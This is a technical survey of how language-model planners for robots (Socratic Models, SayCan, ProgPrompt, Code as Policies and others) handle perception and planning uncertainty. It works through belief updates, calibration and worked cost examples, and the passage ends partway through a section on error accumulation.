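# Socratic Models and Language-Model Planners for Robots: What They Assume About Uncertainty and Where They Fail

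## High-level robot policies and two sources of uncertainty

A language-model planner is a robot system that uses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, to choose the robot's actions and their order. Many older frameworks rely on solutions that engineers handcraft for each task (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026, *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*). Language models offered a way to reduce this work because text from the web already contains a lot of household knowledge, such as that plates are in kitchens and dining rooms and that a cook breaks eggs before whisking them (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *LAMPP*). Since 2022, researchers have connected such models to cameras and robot arms. An early example is *Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022), a framework in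 which separately trained models cooperate by passing text to one another.

A household robot can be wrong about what is in front of it or about what to do next. These mistakes need different fixes, and a planner that cannot distinguish them will often apply the wrong one.

### The parts of a robot that fetches a mug

Suppose a person at a desk tells a household robot in the hallway, "Fetch me a mug." The robot has to go to the right room, find a mug, pick it up and bring it back.

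A skill is a short behaviour the robot can already perform. It looks simple from the outside, but a controller has to turn camera images into arm and wheel movements the whole time. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), each of the kitchen robot's skills has a short description in words, such as "find a sponge". The robot had 551 skills in seven families, covering 17 objects.

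The high-level policy chooses the next skill or subgoal and leaves the movement to a low-level controller. *$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026), which describes a recent two-level robot model, divides the work the same way, with the high-level policy determining which subtask is appropriate now and the low-level policy determining how to execute it. In the mug example, the high-level policy chooses "go to the kitchen" and the low-level controller steers around the chairs. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the current form of this arrangement, in which a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) writes short instructions for a controller that moves the arms.

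The third part is the observation model, which relates camera images to statements about the world. A typical one is an object detector, which might draw a box around something on the counter and label it "mug" with a score of 0.4. Planning theory usually defines the observation model in the opposite direction, as the probability of each possible image given the true state of the world. Bayes' rule links the two directions, so a score for "mug, given this image" can serve as evidence in a calculation that starts from "this image, given a mug". Li and colleagues do roughly this when they rescale a navigation system's score for "the goal object is here" and treat the result as the probability of the observation.

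### Partial observability and belief

A robot almost never sees everything that matters, because some things are out of view and its sensors show others badly. This is called partial observability. Azran and colleagues illustrate it with two simulated household tasks. In one, the robot must carry a bowl to the sink, but the bowl is inside a cabinet and nothing in the image shows that it is there. In the other, a radio sits behind the robot's gripper, and the vision-language model's answer is that the robot is holding the book it needs to shelve.

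The standard way to plan under these conditions is to keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world given everything the robot has observed so far. The mathematics came from operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it to artificial intelligence. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, survey its later use in robots, from navigation to grasping. After each action and observation the system revises the belief in two steps, a prediction and a correction:

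$$\hat{b}(x) = \sum_{y} P(x \mid y, u)\, b(y), \qquad b_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{1}{\eta}\, P(z \mid x, u)\, \hat{b}(x)$$

Here $b$ is the old belief, $u$ the action, $z$ the new observation, $y$ a possible earlier state and $x$ a possible new one. The first formula predicts how likely each new state is after the action. The second applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the prediction by the observation model, $P(z \mid x, u)$, and $\eta$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add to one.

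With the mug this is easy to do by hand. Say the mug is either on the counter or in the cupboard, with even odds, and a look at the counter gives the right answer 85 percent of the time. One look that comes back "mug" raises the belief in "on the counter" from 0.50 to 0.85. A second independent look with the same answer raises it to 0.97. But if the robot had begun with only a 10 percent belief that this household leaves mugs out, the first look would have raised it to just 0.39. The image and the detector score are identical in the two cases, and the sensible conclusion is different. (Two frames from the same angle are hardly independent, so in practice the second look is worth less than the arithmetic suggests.)

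The 85 percent comes from a textbook puzzle that Lauri and colleagues use, in which an agent must open one of two doors. It gains 10 points if it finds the treasure and loses 100 if it finds the tiger, and it can give up 1 point to listen first. After one listen, opening the better door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5. After two listens that agree, the value is about +6.7. An agent that keeps only its best guess would open the same door in both cases, because its guess is the same. Only a policy that uses the belief can account for the gain from listening again.

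### Why a probable sentence is not a workable plan

Language models also produce probabilities, and it is tempting to treat them as the robot's confidence in its plan. A language model assigns a probability to a text piece by piece, each piece (a token, roughly a word or part of one) conditional on those before it, and multiplies the results:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(w_j \mid w_1, \dots, w_{j-1})$$

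The result measures how likely this wording is as a continuation of the prompt, which differs in several ways from the chance that a plan will work.

Longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities because the probabilities of their words are multiplied together. If every word gets a probability of 0.8, "pick up the mug" scores 0.41 and "pick up the white mug that is standing next to the sink" scores 0.07, even though the robot would do the same thing in both cases. For this reason, Ren, Dixit and colleagues, in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), call the raw probability a rather poor scoring function for plan steps. A common correction is to take the $n$-th root of the product, where $n$ is the number of words. This gives both sentences 0.8 in this toy case, but the result is still a score for the wording.

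Synonyms cause a subtler problem because different strings for the same thing compete for a fixed amount of probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with "computer" and "PC". If a model gives "mug" 0.25, "cup" 0.20, "coffee mug" 0.15 and "kettle" 0.30, the first three strings together have twice the probability of "kettle". But "kettle" is the most probable single string, so a robot that chooses by string probability fetches the wrong object.

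A deeper problem is that plausible text may not suit the particular robot or home. Ahn and colleagues imagine asking a language model how a robot would bring someone an apple. It might reply that the robot could go to a nearby store and buy one, which is impossible for a robot that can only drive around a kitchen and grip things. Even "pick up the mug", a skill the robot does have, is the wrong next step when the robot is still in the hallway. Their analysis therefore separates the probability that a skill is the right next step for the instruction from the probability that it would succeed if the robot tried it now. Text alone provides some information about the first probability and very little about the second.

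A model can also state its confidence in words ("I am 80 percent sure"). In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress that stated confidence and token probabilities are not interchangeable. System builders sometimes have to use stated confidence because, according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), most deployed models do not expose token probabilities.

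### Two uncertainties, and two things that resemble them

Observation uncertainty is how unsure the system should be about whether the observation model's description of the world is correct. Language-model uncertainty is how unsure it should be about whether the language model's proposed step, or a piece of background knowledge behind it, is correct. Either can differ from the model's own confidence score. For example, if a detector outputs 0.95 for a grey smudge, observation uncertainty is still high.

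Observation uncertainty and language-model uncertainty can each be high while the other is low. Suppose a robot looking for a mug has reached the kitchen, the light is off, and something pale stands at the far end of the counter. Language-model uncertainty is low because going to the kitchen was clearly the right step, but observation uncertainty is high because the pale object could be a mug or a sugar bowl. Now suppose the light is on, the counter is clear, and the robot has a full view of the room with no mug in sight. Observation uncertainty about the counter is close to zero, but this family might keep its mugs in the cupboard on the left, in the dishwasher, or on a shelf in the study. The language model will always produce an answer, but general knowledge about homes supports it only weakly, so language-model uncertainty is high.

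Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, similarly distinguish perception uncertainty from decision uncertainty, and note that decision uncertainty can persist when perception is perfect. Their example is a robot that detects every obstacle in a room and still plans a path through one of them. They separate the two because a single combined score does not show what to repair. Driving closer to the pale object helps in the dark kitchen but not in the bright one, where the robot should open a cupboard or ask.

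An ambiguous instruction is a separate source of uncertainty. If a blue mug and a white mug stand side by side, the robot may see both clearly and know how to fetch either, but still not know which one the person wants. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) traces one kind of uncertainty to the wording of human commands and another to partial observability. Ren and colleagues give an example with higher stakes, in which the robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when one bowl on the counter is plastic and the other is metal. Ambiguity is easy to confuse with language-model uncertainty, since both can appear as an even split between two candidate steps. Asking the person resolves which mug they want, but it may not resolve which cupboard to open if the person is a guest who doesn't know the kitchen.

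Another source of uncertainty is whether a skill works when the robot tries it. Suppose the robot's grip on a wet handle holds four times in five. Even when the mug is in plain view and "pick up the mug" is the correct step, one attempt in five fails. Azran and colleagues model this by letting the same action, from the same starting position, lead randomly to different outcomes. Plan success (whether the chosen steps were right for the instruction) is therefore measured separately from execution success (whether the robot then achieved the task).

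### Calibration

A probability is useful to a planner only if its source is calibrated, meaning that claims made with 80 percent confidence are true 80 percent of the time. If a detector labels 200 objects "mug" with a score of 0.9 and 180 of them are mugs, the score is calibrated at that level. If only 120 are mugs, the detector is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Calibration is a property of many predictions, and it differs from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the wrong answers.

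Neither component can be assumed to pass this test. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection*, tested three detectors that accept any object name as a query. One of them, Grounding DINO, gave an average score of 0.52 to large objects in ordinary photographs and 0.18 to small ones. The detectors often drew the right box around a small object but gave it a score near 0.1, so a cut-off at 0.3 would discard it. A robot using that cut-off could miss a mug across the room. The scores were too low for objects of every size, especially small ones, so the problem here is underconfidence rather than the usual worry of overconfidence.

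On the language side, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. Anyone who builds a planner on such a model therefore has to measure its calibration on the robot's own tasks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also warn that when developers chain models together, an overconfident mistake in one component passes straight into the next.

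### Open-loop and closed-loop planning

In open-loop planning, the high-level policy writes the whole sequence of steps at the start, and the robot carries it out without consulting the policy again. In closed-loop planning, the robot observes the result of each step, and the policy uses it to choose the next one. If fetching the mug takes five steps and each works 90 percent of the time, an open-loop plan succeeds about 59 percent of the time. If the robot notices each failure and can retry that step once, the figure rises to about 95 percent. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the robot recognises every failure and that failed attempts do no harm, whereas a dropped mug may break.

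How often control returns to the policy is a design choice. For systems that use a fixed timer, Hu and colleagues recommend running the low-level controller for about four to eight seconds before the planner takes a new observation. Much longer intervals led to timeouts on multi-step tasks, and much shorter ones required more computation.

A closed-loop planner still needs a belief, however. In Azran and colleagues' hidden-bowl task, a planner that commits to one reading of the image sends the robot towards a bowl it cannot see, looks again, finds nothing that changes the reading, and produces the same plan, a cycle it can repeat indefinitely. A system that assigned some probability to the bowl being in the cabinet would have a reason to open the cabinet.

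### Which quantities reach the high-level policy

A robot with all these parts computes several numbers that bear on its next step: the detector's score for the mug, the probability the language model gave to "go to the kitchen", and perhaps an estimate of whether the grip will hold. Each number affects the robot's behaviour only if the component that chooses the next step uses it.

In 2023, Li and colleagues wrote that earlier work using language models to specify high-level policies, including Socratic Models, accounted for neither the language model's uncertainty nor the observation model's when generating the policy. That description does not fit every system of the period. The robot of Ahn and colleagues chose skills by multiplying the language model's score for each skill by a learned estimate that the skill would succeed. Robotics also had methods for planning with beliefs long before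 then, and *Seeing is Believing* (2025) has since combined them with vision-language models on a real household robot. Yet in September 2026, Azran and colleagues still found two main ways of putting a vision-language model into a planning loop, either having it write the plan itself or having it supply the facts for a conventional planner, and both typically commit to a single output of the model.

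## How language models order a robot's steps in Socratic Models and similar systems

In Socratic Models, the component that chooses the next step receives no probabilities. Zeng and colleagues define such a system as a graph in which each node is a pretrained model or an outside program, such as a web search, and each link carries language. It is a clear example of model chaining, in which one model's output is written into the next model's prompt. They also used this design for an image captioner, a cooking assistant and a program that answers questions about first-person video. The paper covers the robot in one short section and an appendix.

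### From a camera image to a moving arm

The robot is a simulated UR5, a common industrial arm, at a table with coloured blocks and bowls. After a person types an instruction, four components act in turn:

1. ViLD, an object detector that accepts any object name as a query, finds the objects in the camera image, and the program writes their names into a list.
2. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI introduced in 2020, receives the list, the instruction and some worked examples. It continues the text with numbered function calls, each naming an object to pick up and a place to put it.
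3. A template turns each call into a sentence with a fixed pattern.
4. A policy that researchers have already trained to follow such sentences moves the arm.

Here is one run in miniature, with invented objects and scores:

```
ViLD       yellow block 0.91,  blue bowl 0.87,  green block 0.38
           --> scores and box positions dropped here

prompt     objects = ["yellow block", "blue bowl", "green block"]
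           # put every block in the bowl

GPT-3      Step 1. robot.pick_and_place("yellow block", "blue bowl")
           Step 2. robot.pick_and_place("green block", "blue bowl")
           --> token probabilities dropped here

template   Pick the yellow block and place it on the blue bowl.

policy     the arm moves
           --> no result goes back to GPT-3
```

The green block, which scored 0.38, might be a shadow. It appears in the prompt just like the yellow block, so GPT-3 plans a step for it. GPT-3 computes a probability for every token of the plan, but the pipeline keeps only the tokens. The prompt format has no place for a step's outcome, so if the arm drops the yellow block, it still goes on to step 2.

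Zeng and colleagues deliberately chose prompting and code generation for their robot, and they contrast it with Ahn and colleagues' robot, which relies on joint probabilistic inference.

The worked examples in the prompt matter as much as the list. They cover five table scenes and eight instructions, and every instruction leads to at least one pick-and-place call. One of the eight is "undo that", so a person who sees a mistake can correct it by typing. No example shows a request the robot should refuse or question. GPT-3 continues patterns, so it would probably still produce a call when asked for a block that isn't on the table, though the paper reports no test of this.

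GPT-3 writes function calls because its free-form sentences sometimes used phrases or prepositions that were absent from the policy's training data. The policy was more likely to act correctly when a sentence resembled its training phrases.

The vision models needed similar adjustments. In the appendix, Zeng and colleagues describe ViLD and CLIP (a model that scores how well an image fits a text, which the arm's policy also uses) as brittle in this scene because it was simulated and its objects were not natural ones. Good performance required an overhead camera, only four colours (red, green, yellow and blue) and different object names. The researchers called the blocks "boxes" and the bowls "circles", since bowls look circular from above. Without these changes the system still completed many tasks, "but less consistently". The researchers had therefore removed much of the observation uncertainty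 by hand before the planner received its list.

### Numbers for captions, examples for the robot

The paper reports many measurements, but only for its other applications. On 100 random images from MS COCO, a standard captioning dataset, the Socratic captioner scored 44.5 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption matches human-written ones. The best earlier method without task-specific training scored 18.0. With three example captions in the prompt, the Socratic captioner's score rose to 76.3, still far below the 152.4 of ClipCap, a system trained on captioned images. A second system, which matched videos to captions, ranked a correct caption first for 44.7 percent of videos, against 40.3 percent for the vision model alone. The gain came from speech in the soundtrack, and for the one-third of videos with long transcripts, the figure rose from 41.5 to 54.9 percent.

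A test with a captioning dataset named Concadia is a warning about such scores. There the prompt held the text of the article around each picture as well as the object names from the vision model. The Socratic system scored 38.9, and a rival that its developers had trained on the dataset scored 11.3. Then Zeng and colleagues removed the object names, so that GPT-3 wrote captions for pictures with no visual information at all, and the score went up to 40.1. A chain of models can evidently score well while its observation model contributes nothing. (For descriptions of what a picture shows, the object names did help a little, 22.6 against 20.6.)

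Wrong labels also passed from one model to the next. In one first-person video of a staircase, the vision model listed a hamster and a human leg, and the language model's summary repeated both. When asked whom the wearer had interacted with that day, the system answered "woman, hamster". A sound model that ranked "footsteps" highest led to a better summary of the staircase video. The language model can also correct errors by omitting labels that don't fit. Given "nursing home, landfill, living room" as possible places, along with wine and a woman, it described someone enjoying a glass of wine with a friend. Zeng and colleagues warn that it could omit a rare event that really happened in the same way.

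In the MS COCO captioner, GPT-3 writes up to 20 candidate captions, CLIP scores each against the image, and the captioner outputs the best match. The robot lacks this safeguard and sends a single plan straight to the arm.

For the robot, the paper offers example rollouts, which are recorded runs of single tasks. In them, the arm stacks blocks of different colours and follows instructions that depend on order or on the difference between clockwise and counterclockwise. The paper reports no success rate, number of trials or comparison with another planner for the robot tasks. The rollouts show that the chain can work, but not how often it works or which part breaks when it fails.

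### A planner with no view of the room

The list of object names was an addition to an earlier idea. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (January 2022), Huang, Abbeel and colleagues had asked language models to plan household tasks without any information about the home. "Zero-shot" means without any training for the task.

"Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners" tested GPT-3 in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activity in which every step combines one of 42 basic actions with objects, for a total of 47,522 allowed steps. Given a task such as "make breakfast", GPT-3 wrote plans that people found convincing, but only 7.8 percent of the plans could run in the simulator. Free text often has no exact counterpart among the allowed steps. For example, "open TV" should be "switch on TV", and the simulator recognises neither the action nor the object in "microwave the chocolate milk".

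Huang and colleagues therefore added a translation stage. The system first looks through 204 example tasks for the one most similar to the new task and puts its plan in the prompt. The language model then proposes several phrases for the next step. A second, smaller language model converts each phrase $\hat{a}$ and each allowed step $a$ into vectors, and the system chooses

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\Big[\max_{\hat{a}}\; C\big(f(\hat{a}), f(a)\big) + \beta\, P(\hat{a})\Big]$$

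Here $f$ converts text to vectors, $C$ is the cosine similarity between two vectors, $P$ is the average log probability per token of the phrase, and $\beta$ is a weight. The allowed step goes into the prompt instead of the original phrase, and the process repeats for the next step. This keeps one odd phrase from causing errors in the rest of the plan.

The formula includes a probability, and the plan ends if the best score falls below a threshold. But $C$ measures how similar two phrases are in meaning and $P$ scores only the wording, so neither depends on the room the robot is in. The threshold can also stop the robot halfway through a task, which is different from declining the task at the start.

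Translation made many more plans executable but fewer of them correct. The share of executable plans rose from 18 to 79 percent for a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, and from 8 to 73 percent for GPT-3. Ten human judges decided whether each plan would complete its task. The share they judged correct fell from 65 to 55 percent for Codex and from 78 to 66 percent for GPT-3. They judged 70 percent correct among plans that people had written in the simulator's restricted format.

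Two kinds of error accounted for much of the drop. The translation model handled compound phrases such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" badly. Some plans also ended too early, partly because the simulator lacked an action the task needed, so no allowed step came close enough. The threshold arguably worked as intended in those cases, but the judges still saw an incomplete plan.

Executability alone is a poor measure of a plan's quality. GPT-2, a much weaker model, produced executable plans 39 percent of the time without any translation, largely because it copied the example plan regardless of the question. Huang and colleagues therefore also counted plans that were both executable and rated correct by at least 70 percent of the judges. Human plans met both conditions 66 percent of the time, and the language models' plans did so far less often.

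The design assumes a typical home with one object of each kind, so the paper notes that it cannot do a task like stacking two plates beside a cup. For "fetch me a mug", the planner would produce much the same steps in every house, including one where the mugs are in the study.

### Subgoals in learned text

Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021) trained their language models in *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, whereas Huang et al. and Zeng et al. used theirs without further training. A controller, which is the high-level policy, writes a subgoal in English, such as "pick up the apple", and an executor turns it into movements. The text is "latent" because most of the training demonstrations record only images and actions, so the learning algorithm has to infer the subgoals.

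Only 2,000 of about 21,000 demonstrations came with written subgoals. For the rest, the algorithm repeatedly cuts each demonstration into segments, labels each segment with a description, and retrains the controller and executor on the result. The controller and executor both start from T5-small, a small pretrained language model.

The two parts have different inputs:

$$\pi^{C}(\tau_i \mid \tau_1, \dots, \tau_{i-1},\, g) \qquad\qquad \pi^{E}(a_t \mid a_{<t},\, o_{\le t},\, \tau_i)$$

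The controller $\pi^{C}$ chooses subgoal $\tau_i$ from the goal $g$ and its own earlier subgoals. The executor $\pi^{E}$ chooses action $a_t$ from the current subgoal, the actions so far and the camera images $o$. When the executor judges the subgoal finished, it emits a stop signal, and the controller writes the next subgoal. The controller never receives the images, so it would write the same plan whether the executor had picked up an apple or missed it. This design assumes that the goal and the past subgoals are enough to determine what comes next.

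The system was tested on ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated households with 120 rooms, and received only the goal. In an offline check, the executor's actions matched the expert's exactly on 56 percent of subtasks, and labelling every demonstration by hand would have raised this only to 58 percent. The system's success rate on whole tasks was 0.0 percent.

The system failed mainly at finding things. The demonstrations contain no exploration, so the executor had no example of how to search a room for a glass. When Sharma and colleagues passed every subgoal that began with "find" to a navigation module from another system, success rose from zero to 16.1 percent. With a planner that had access to the true state of the environment, it reached 40.4 percent. The language part was the same in all three versions, so the gains came from knowing where objects are and getting to them. The other 59.6 percent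 of tasks failed even with that information.

The controller could also generate steps that make no sense in a kitchen. When asked to clean a bowl and then slice it, it planned to slice the bowl with a knife.

### Plans as programs

In September 2022 two groups had language models write short computer programs instead of lists of steps. In *ProgPrompt*, Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022) write the prompt as the beginning of a Python file. The prompt imports the robot's actions by name, lists the objects in the scene and includes three example programs, and the language model completes a new function such as `microwave_salmon`. Listing the actions and objects discourages the model from writing steps that the robot can't perform. The programs also contain assertions, which check that a condition holds. For example, before the robot grabs the salmon, the program checks that the robot is close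 to it, and if not, runs a recovery step that finds the salmon first.

On ten VirtualHome tasks, with five runs each, GPT-3 achieved all the goal conditions in 34 percent of runs and Codex in 40 percent. Huang and colleagues' method achieved them in none. The marking was strict because each task had a single correct final state, so a robot that put the cooked salmon on the wrong surface could fail. Programs could also be executable without succeeding. For "make toast", every action in the generated programs ran, but the task never succeeded. The two VirtualHome papers define executability differently. Singh and colleagues count the share of individual actions that can run, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the 73 and 79 percent above.

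The assertions give the plan feedback. In the simulator, the system looks up the relevant object in an exact record of the scene, and a language model decides whether the condition holds. GPT-3's success rate was 34 percent with assertions in the examples and 28 percent without them, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. On a real arm, Singh and colleagues left the assertions out "due to real world uncertainty", so the plans ran without this feedback.

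Singh and colleagues' real robot arm had one skill, which was to grab an object and put it in or on another. ViLD supplied the list of object names. The arm completed seven of nine runs. In one of the failed runs, the plan was correct but the gripper failed. In the other, the task was to sort fruit onto a plate and bottles into a box, with two irrelevant objects on the table, and the robot treated a soup can as a bottle. Singh and colleagues attribute this mistake only to "the model". ViLD could have mislabeled the can, or the language model could have interpreted "bottle" too loosely.

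In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), Codex receives a few example instructions paired with code, then writes a new program that calls the detector and the motors. For "move rightwards until you see the apple", it writes a loop that keeps moving while the detector finds no apple. The program can therefore react to the scene as it runs, though the language model isn't called again.

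Code also works well for arithmetic. On 51 questions about the positions of objects, such as which block is closest to a bowl, Codex's programs were right 98 percent of the time. Direct answers in words were right 35 percent of the time, and answers with written-out reasoning 58 percent.

The program still doesn't receive the detector's confidence scores. On the tabletop robot, the functions it can call return an object's position, outline or average colour, or whether the object is visible. The missing scores matter particularly in loops that stop when an object is detected. If a detector wrongly reports an apple in 2 percent of images, a loop that checks 50 independent images has a 64 percent chance of stopping too soon (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The real figure would be lower because neighbouring images share many of their errors. A program that received scores could require two or three strong detections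 before stopping.

Liang and colleagues tested the method in the simulated tabletop environment that Socratic Models and Inner Monologue had used. Each task had 50 trials. They compared it with a language model that plans in words and with CLIPort, a policy that learned from 30,000 demonstrations. On eight multi-step tasks, such as putting blocks in matching bowls, the success rates were:

| Condition | CLIPort | Planner in words | Code as Policies |
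|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects, familiar instructions | 78.8% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| New objects, familiar instructions | 36.8% | 88.0% | 97.6% |
| New objects, new instructions | 0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |

The middle column comes closest to a success rate for the kind of planner in Socratic Models, although it's for a different system. It suggests that a chain of this type did well on a tidy tabletop but lost about a quarter of its successes when the instructions were new. The results don't show whether bad plans or bad detections caused the failures. On six further tasks that need precise geometry, Code as Policies succeeded 62 to 89 percent of the time. On those tasks, CLIPort succeeded 97 percent of the time with familiar material but failed almost completely with new instructions.

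Liang and colleagues report no success rates for their real-robot demonstrations, just as Zeng and colleagues reported none for theirs in simulation. They write that inaccurate detections could explain many of the real-world failures. Their tabletop detector found blocks more reliably under the name "square" than under "block", the same sensitivity to names that had led to bowls being called "circles". The list of objects on the table was fixed in advance, and the system allowed only one object of each kind because it could not reliably tell duplicates apart across images. They also state two assumptions, that every instruction is feasible and that nobody can tell beforehand whether a response will be correct.

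Two later systems, ALRM and RACAS, add some of what was missing by joining code generation, execution and monitoring in a persistent closed loop (*Code as Agent Harness*, 2026). The harder problem is grounding, which means linking the words of a plan to particular objects, places and abilities. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code-writing models, still calls it the central bottleneck for robot code, because programs are made of discrete symbols, while the physical world is continuous and partly random.

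### What made these designs attractive

The most obvious benefit was lower cost. Zeng's group trained nothing new and ran all its experiments on one machine with a single graphics processor and paid access to models such as GPT-3. Retraining a model with more than 100 billion parameters was sometimes prohibitively expensive, and Zeng and colleagues say it can also make the model less robust to unfamiliar data. In the tabletop comparison, Code as Policies needed one example per task, while CLIPort was trained on 30,000 demonstrations. However, the arm's policy in Socratic Models and the skills in ProgPrompt had already been trained, so the planner only saved the training that would have connected these parts to one another.

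People can also read the plans, so someone who knows nothing about neural networks can check a step, such as putting the green block in the blue bowl, before the arm moves. They can spot a wrong step, like slicing a bowl, but not a wrong object list unless they can also see the table.

The modules are interchangeable. Liang and colleagues used one detector for the tabletop and another for the kitchen, and in ProgPrompt a new robot needs only a new list of imported actions. The jump from 0 to 16 percent in ALFRED came from swapping in another group's navigation module. Text makes these swaps easy because every module can read or write it. In these systems, the text included names and commands but not the scores.

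The designs differ in what else they supply to the planner:

| Design | What the planner receives | Any confidence value? | Feedback during the task | Can it decline to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic Models robot, Zeng and colleagues | Object names, the instruction, eight worked instructions | No | Only a person's next instruction | No example of declining in the prompt |
| Zero-shot planner, Huang and colleagues | The task name and one similar plan | Its own score for wording | None | It ends the plan when the score is too low |
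| Latent language, Sharma and colleagues | The goal and its earlier subgoals | No | A signal that the executor has stopped, with no report of success | No |
| ProgPrompt in simulation, Singh and colleagues | Action names, object names, three example programs | No | Assertions checked against the simulator's exact state | No, but it can run recovery steps |
| ProgPrompt on a real arm, Singh and colleagues | One action, object names from ViLD, example programs | No | None | No |
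| Code as Policies, Liang and colleagues | The instruction, function names, example code | No; detector functions return positions or yes/no answers | The running program can check the scene again | It can speak to the user, but the design assumes feasible instructions |

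## What a planner cannot know when perception reaches it as text

The Socratic Models robot drops the detector's scores before the language model starts to plan. This matters only if the scores would sometimes change what the planner does, and a case with just two possible actions is enough to show that they would.

### The belief and the label

An ideal policy chooses the action with the lowest expected cost under its belief:

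$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(b) = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{x} b(x)\, C(a, x)$$

Here $b(x)$ is the probability of state $x$, and $C(a,x)$ is the cost of action $a$ if $x$ is the true state. In a chained system, the observation model first reduces the belief to its most probable state, and the planner works from that:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} b(x), \qquad a = g(\hat{x}, \ell)$$

The symbol $\ell$ stands for the instruction and everything else in the prompt, and $g$ stands for whatever the language model does with the prompt. Many different beliefs produce the same prompt, and the same prompt leads to the same choice (or the same odds for each choice), however capable $g$ is.

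Suppose the robot's gripper is above a white object that the detector labels "mug". A wrong grasp has a penalty of 10, perhaps because the object is an open sugar bowl. A second look from closer up has a penalty of 1 and shows for certain whether the object is a mug. If the probability of a mug is $p$, grasping now has an expected penalty of $10(1-p)$, while looking again always has a penalty of 1. The robot should therefore look again whenever $p$ is below 0.9.

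| Detector's confidence in "mug" | Expected cost of grasping now | Cost of looking first | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Look |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Grasp |

Both detectors send the word "mug", so a rule based only on that word must either always grasp or always look, and it's wrong in one of the two cases. How much this adds to the average loss depends on how often each case occurs. If a fifth of detections have a confidence of 0.70 and the rest 0.95, always grasping and always looking both have an average loss of 1.0, compared with 0.6 for a rule that uses the confidence. Ignoring the confidence adds the most loss at this mixture, given these numbers. If nearly all detections were of one kind, the better fixed rule would do almost as well as one that uses the confidence.

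Decision theorists call the benefit of the second look its value of information. It is the expected reduction in loss from the final action, here 3 for the first detector and 0.5 for the second. *Value of Information* (2026), which applies the idea to software agents that can question their users, credits it to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). The threshold for looking again also depends on the stakes. If a wrong grasp carried a loss of 100, the robot should look again whenever the probability is below 0.99, so the planner needs the losses as well as the probability.

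The rule depends on calibrated scores, but according to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), scores that are reliable on a benchmark can become unreliable when the task changes. If the second detector were right only 70% of the time when it reported 0.95, the rule would still send the robot straight to the sugar bowl.

A list of names also loses information about objects that aren't on it. If a mug on a dark kitchen counter scores below the detector's cut-off, the planner gets the same list it would get for an empty counter. The robot should turn on the light in the first case and open a cupboard in the second.

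The runner-up label disappears as well, which makes it harder for background knowledge to correct the detector. The rule that Li and colleagues use for this is

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(y)\, p(x \mid y)$$

where $x$ is now the image, $y$ is a label, the language model supplies $p(y)$, and the observation model supplies $p(x \mid y)$. Say the detector's evidence favours "sugar bowl" over "mug" by 0.55 to 0.45, but the object is on a draining rack, where the language model rates a mug four times as likely as a sugar bowl. The products are 0.11 for the sugar bowl and 0.36 for the mug, so the robot should be about 77 percent sure that it's a mug. In a chain, only "sugar bowl" arrives, with no sign that "mug" was a close second.

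In Socratic Models, Zeng and colleagues mention this option as a Bayesian alternative to their own method, with one model acting as the prior and another as the evidence. They cite speech recognition, where engineers had long combined an acoustic model and a language model this way. Li and colleagues later measured what the combination adds when a robot searches a home.

Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, describes a case where detection scores matter but aren't enough to decide. At 22:04 a garden camera detects a person (0.99) with a box (0.82) and perhaps a uniform (0.4). Telling a late courier from a burglar also requires the local burglary rate and whether the household expects a parcel. Soru proposes attaching a probability to every stored fact, and objects that current software for extracting facts from text applies a threshold at the first step, so the confidences never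 reach the agent that needs them. This is a position paper without experiments, but its description of the discarded scores closely fits the tabletop robot.

### What a longer history adds

A robot that looks at an object several times can recover some of the lost information from the labels alone. The sequence "mug, mug, mug" suggests a clearer view than "mug, sugar bowl, mug". Most language-model agents rely on something like this. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) explains that they append every past action and observation to the prompt and leave the model to work out the current state, without writing down a belief.

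*Belief-State Engine* (2026) objects strongly to this practice, arguing that these agents lack a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the next decision. A belief is such a summary, and the paper holds that no amount of reasoning over raw text can replace it. That seems right for a log of labels without scores, because the scores can't be recovered. It's too strong for a log that includes the scores, since a capable enough model could use them to do the Bayesian calculation. Several recent tests examine whether today's models do so.

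### Ten steps in a row

Errors build up over a long task. If each of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.95 and the steps fail independently, all ten succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

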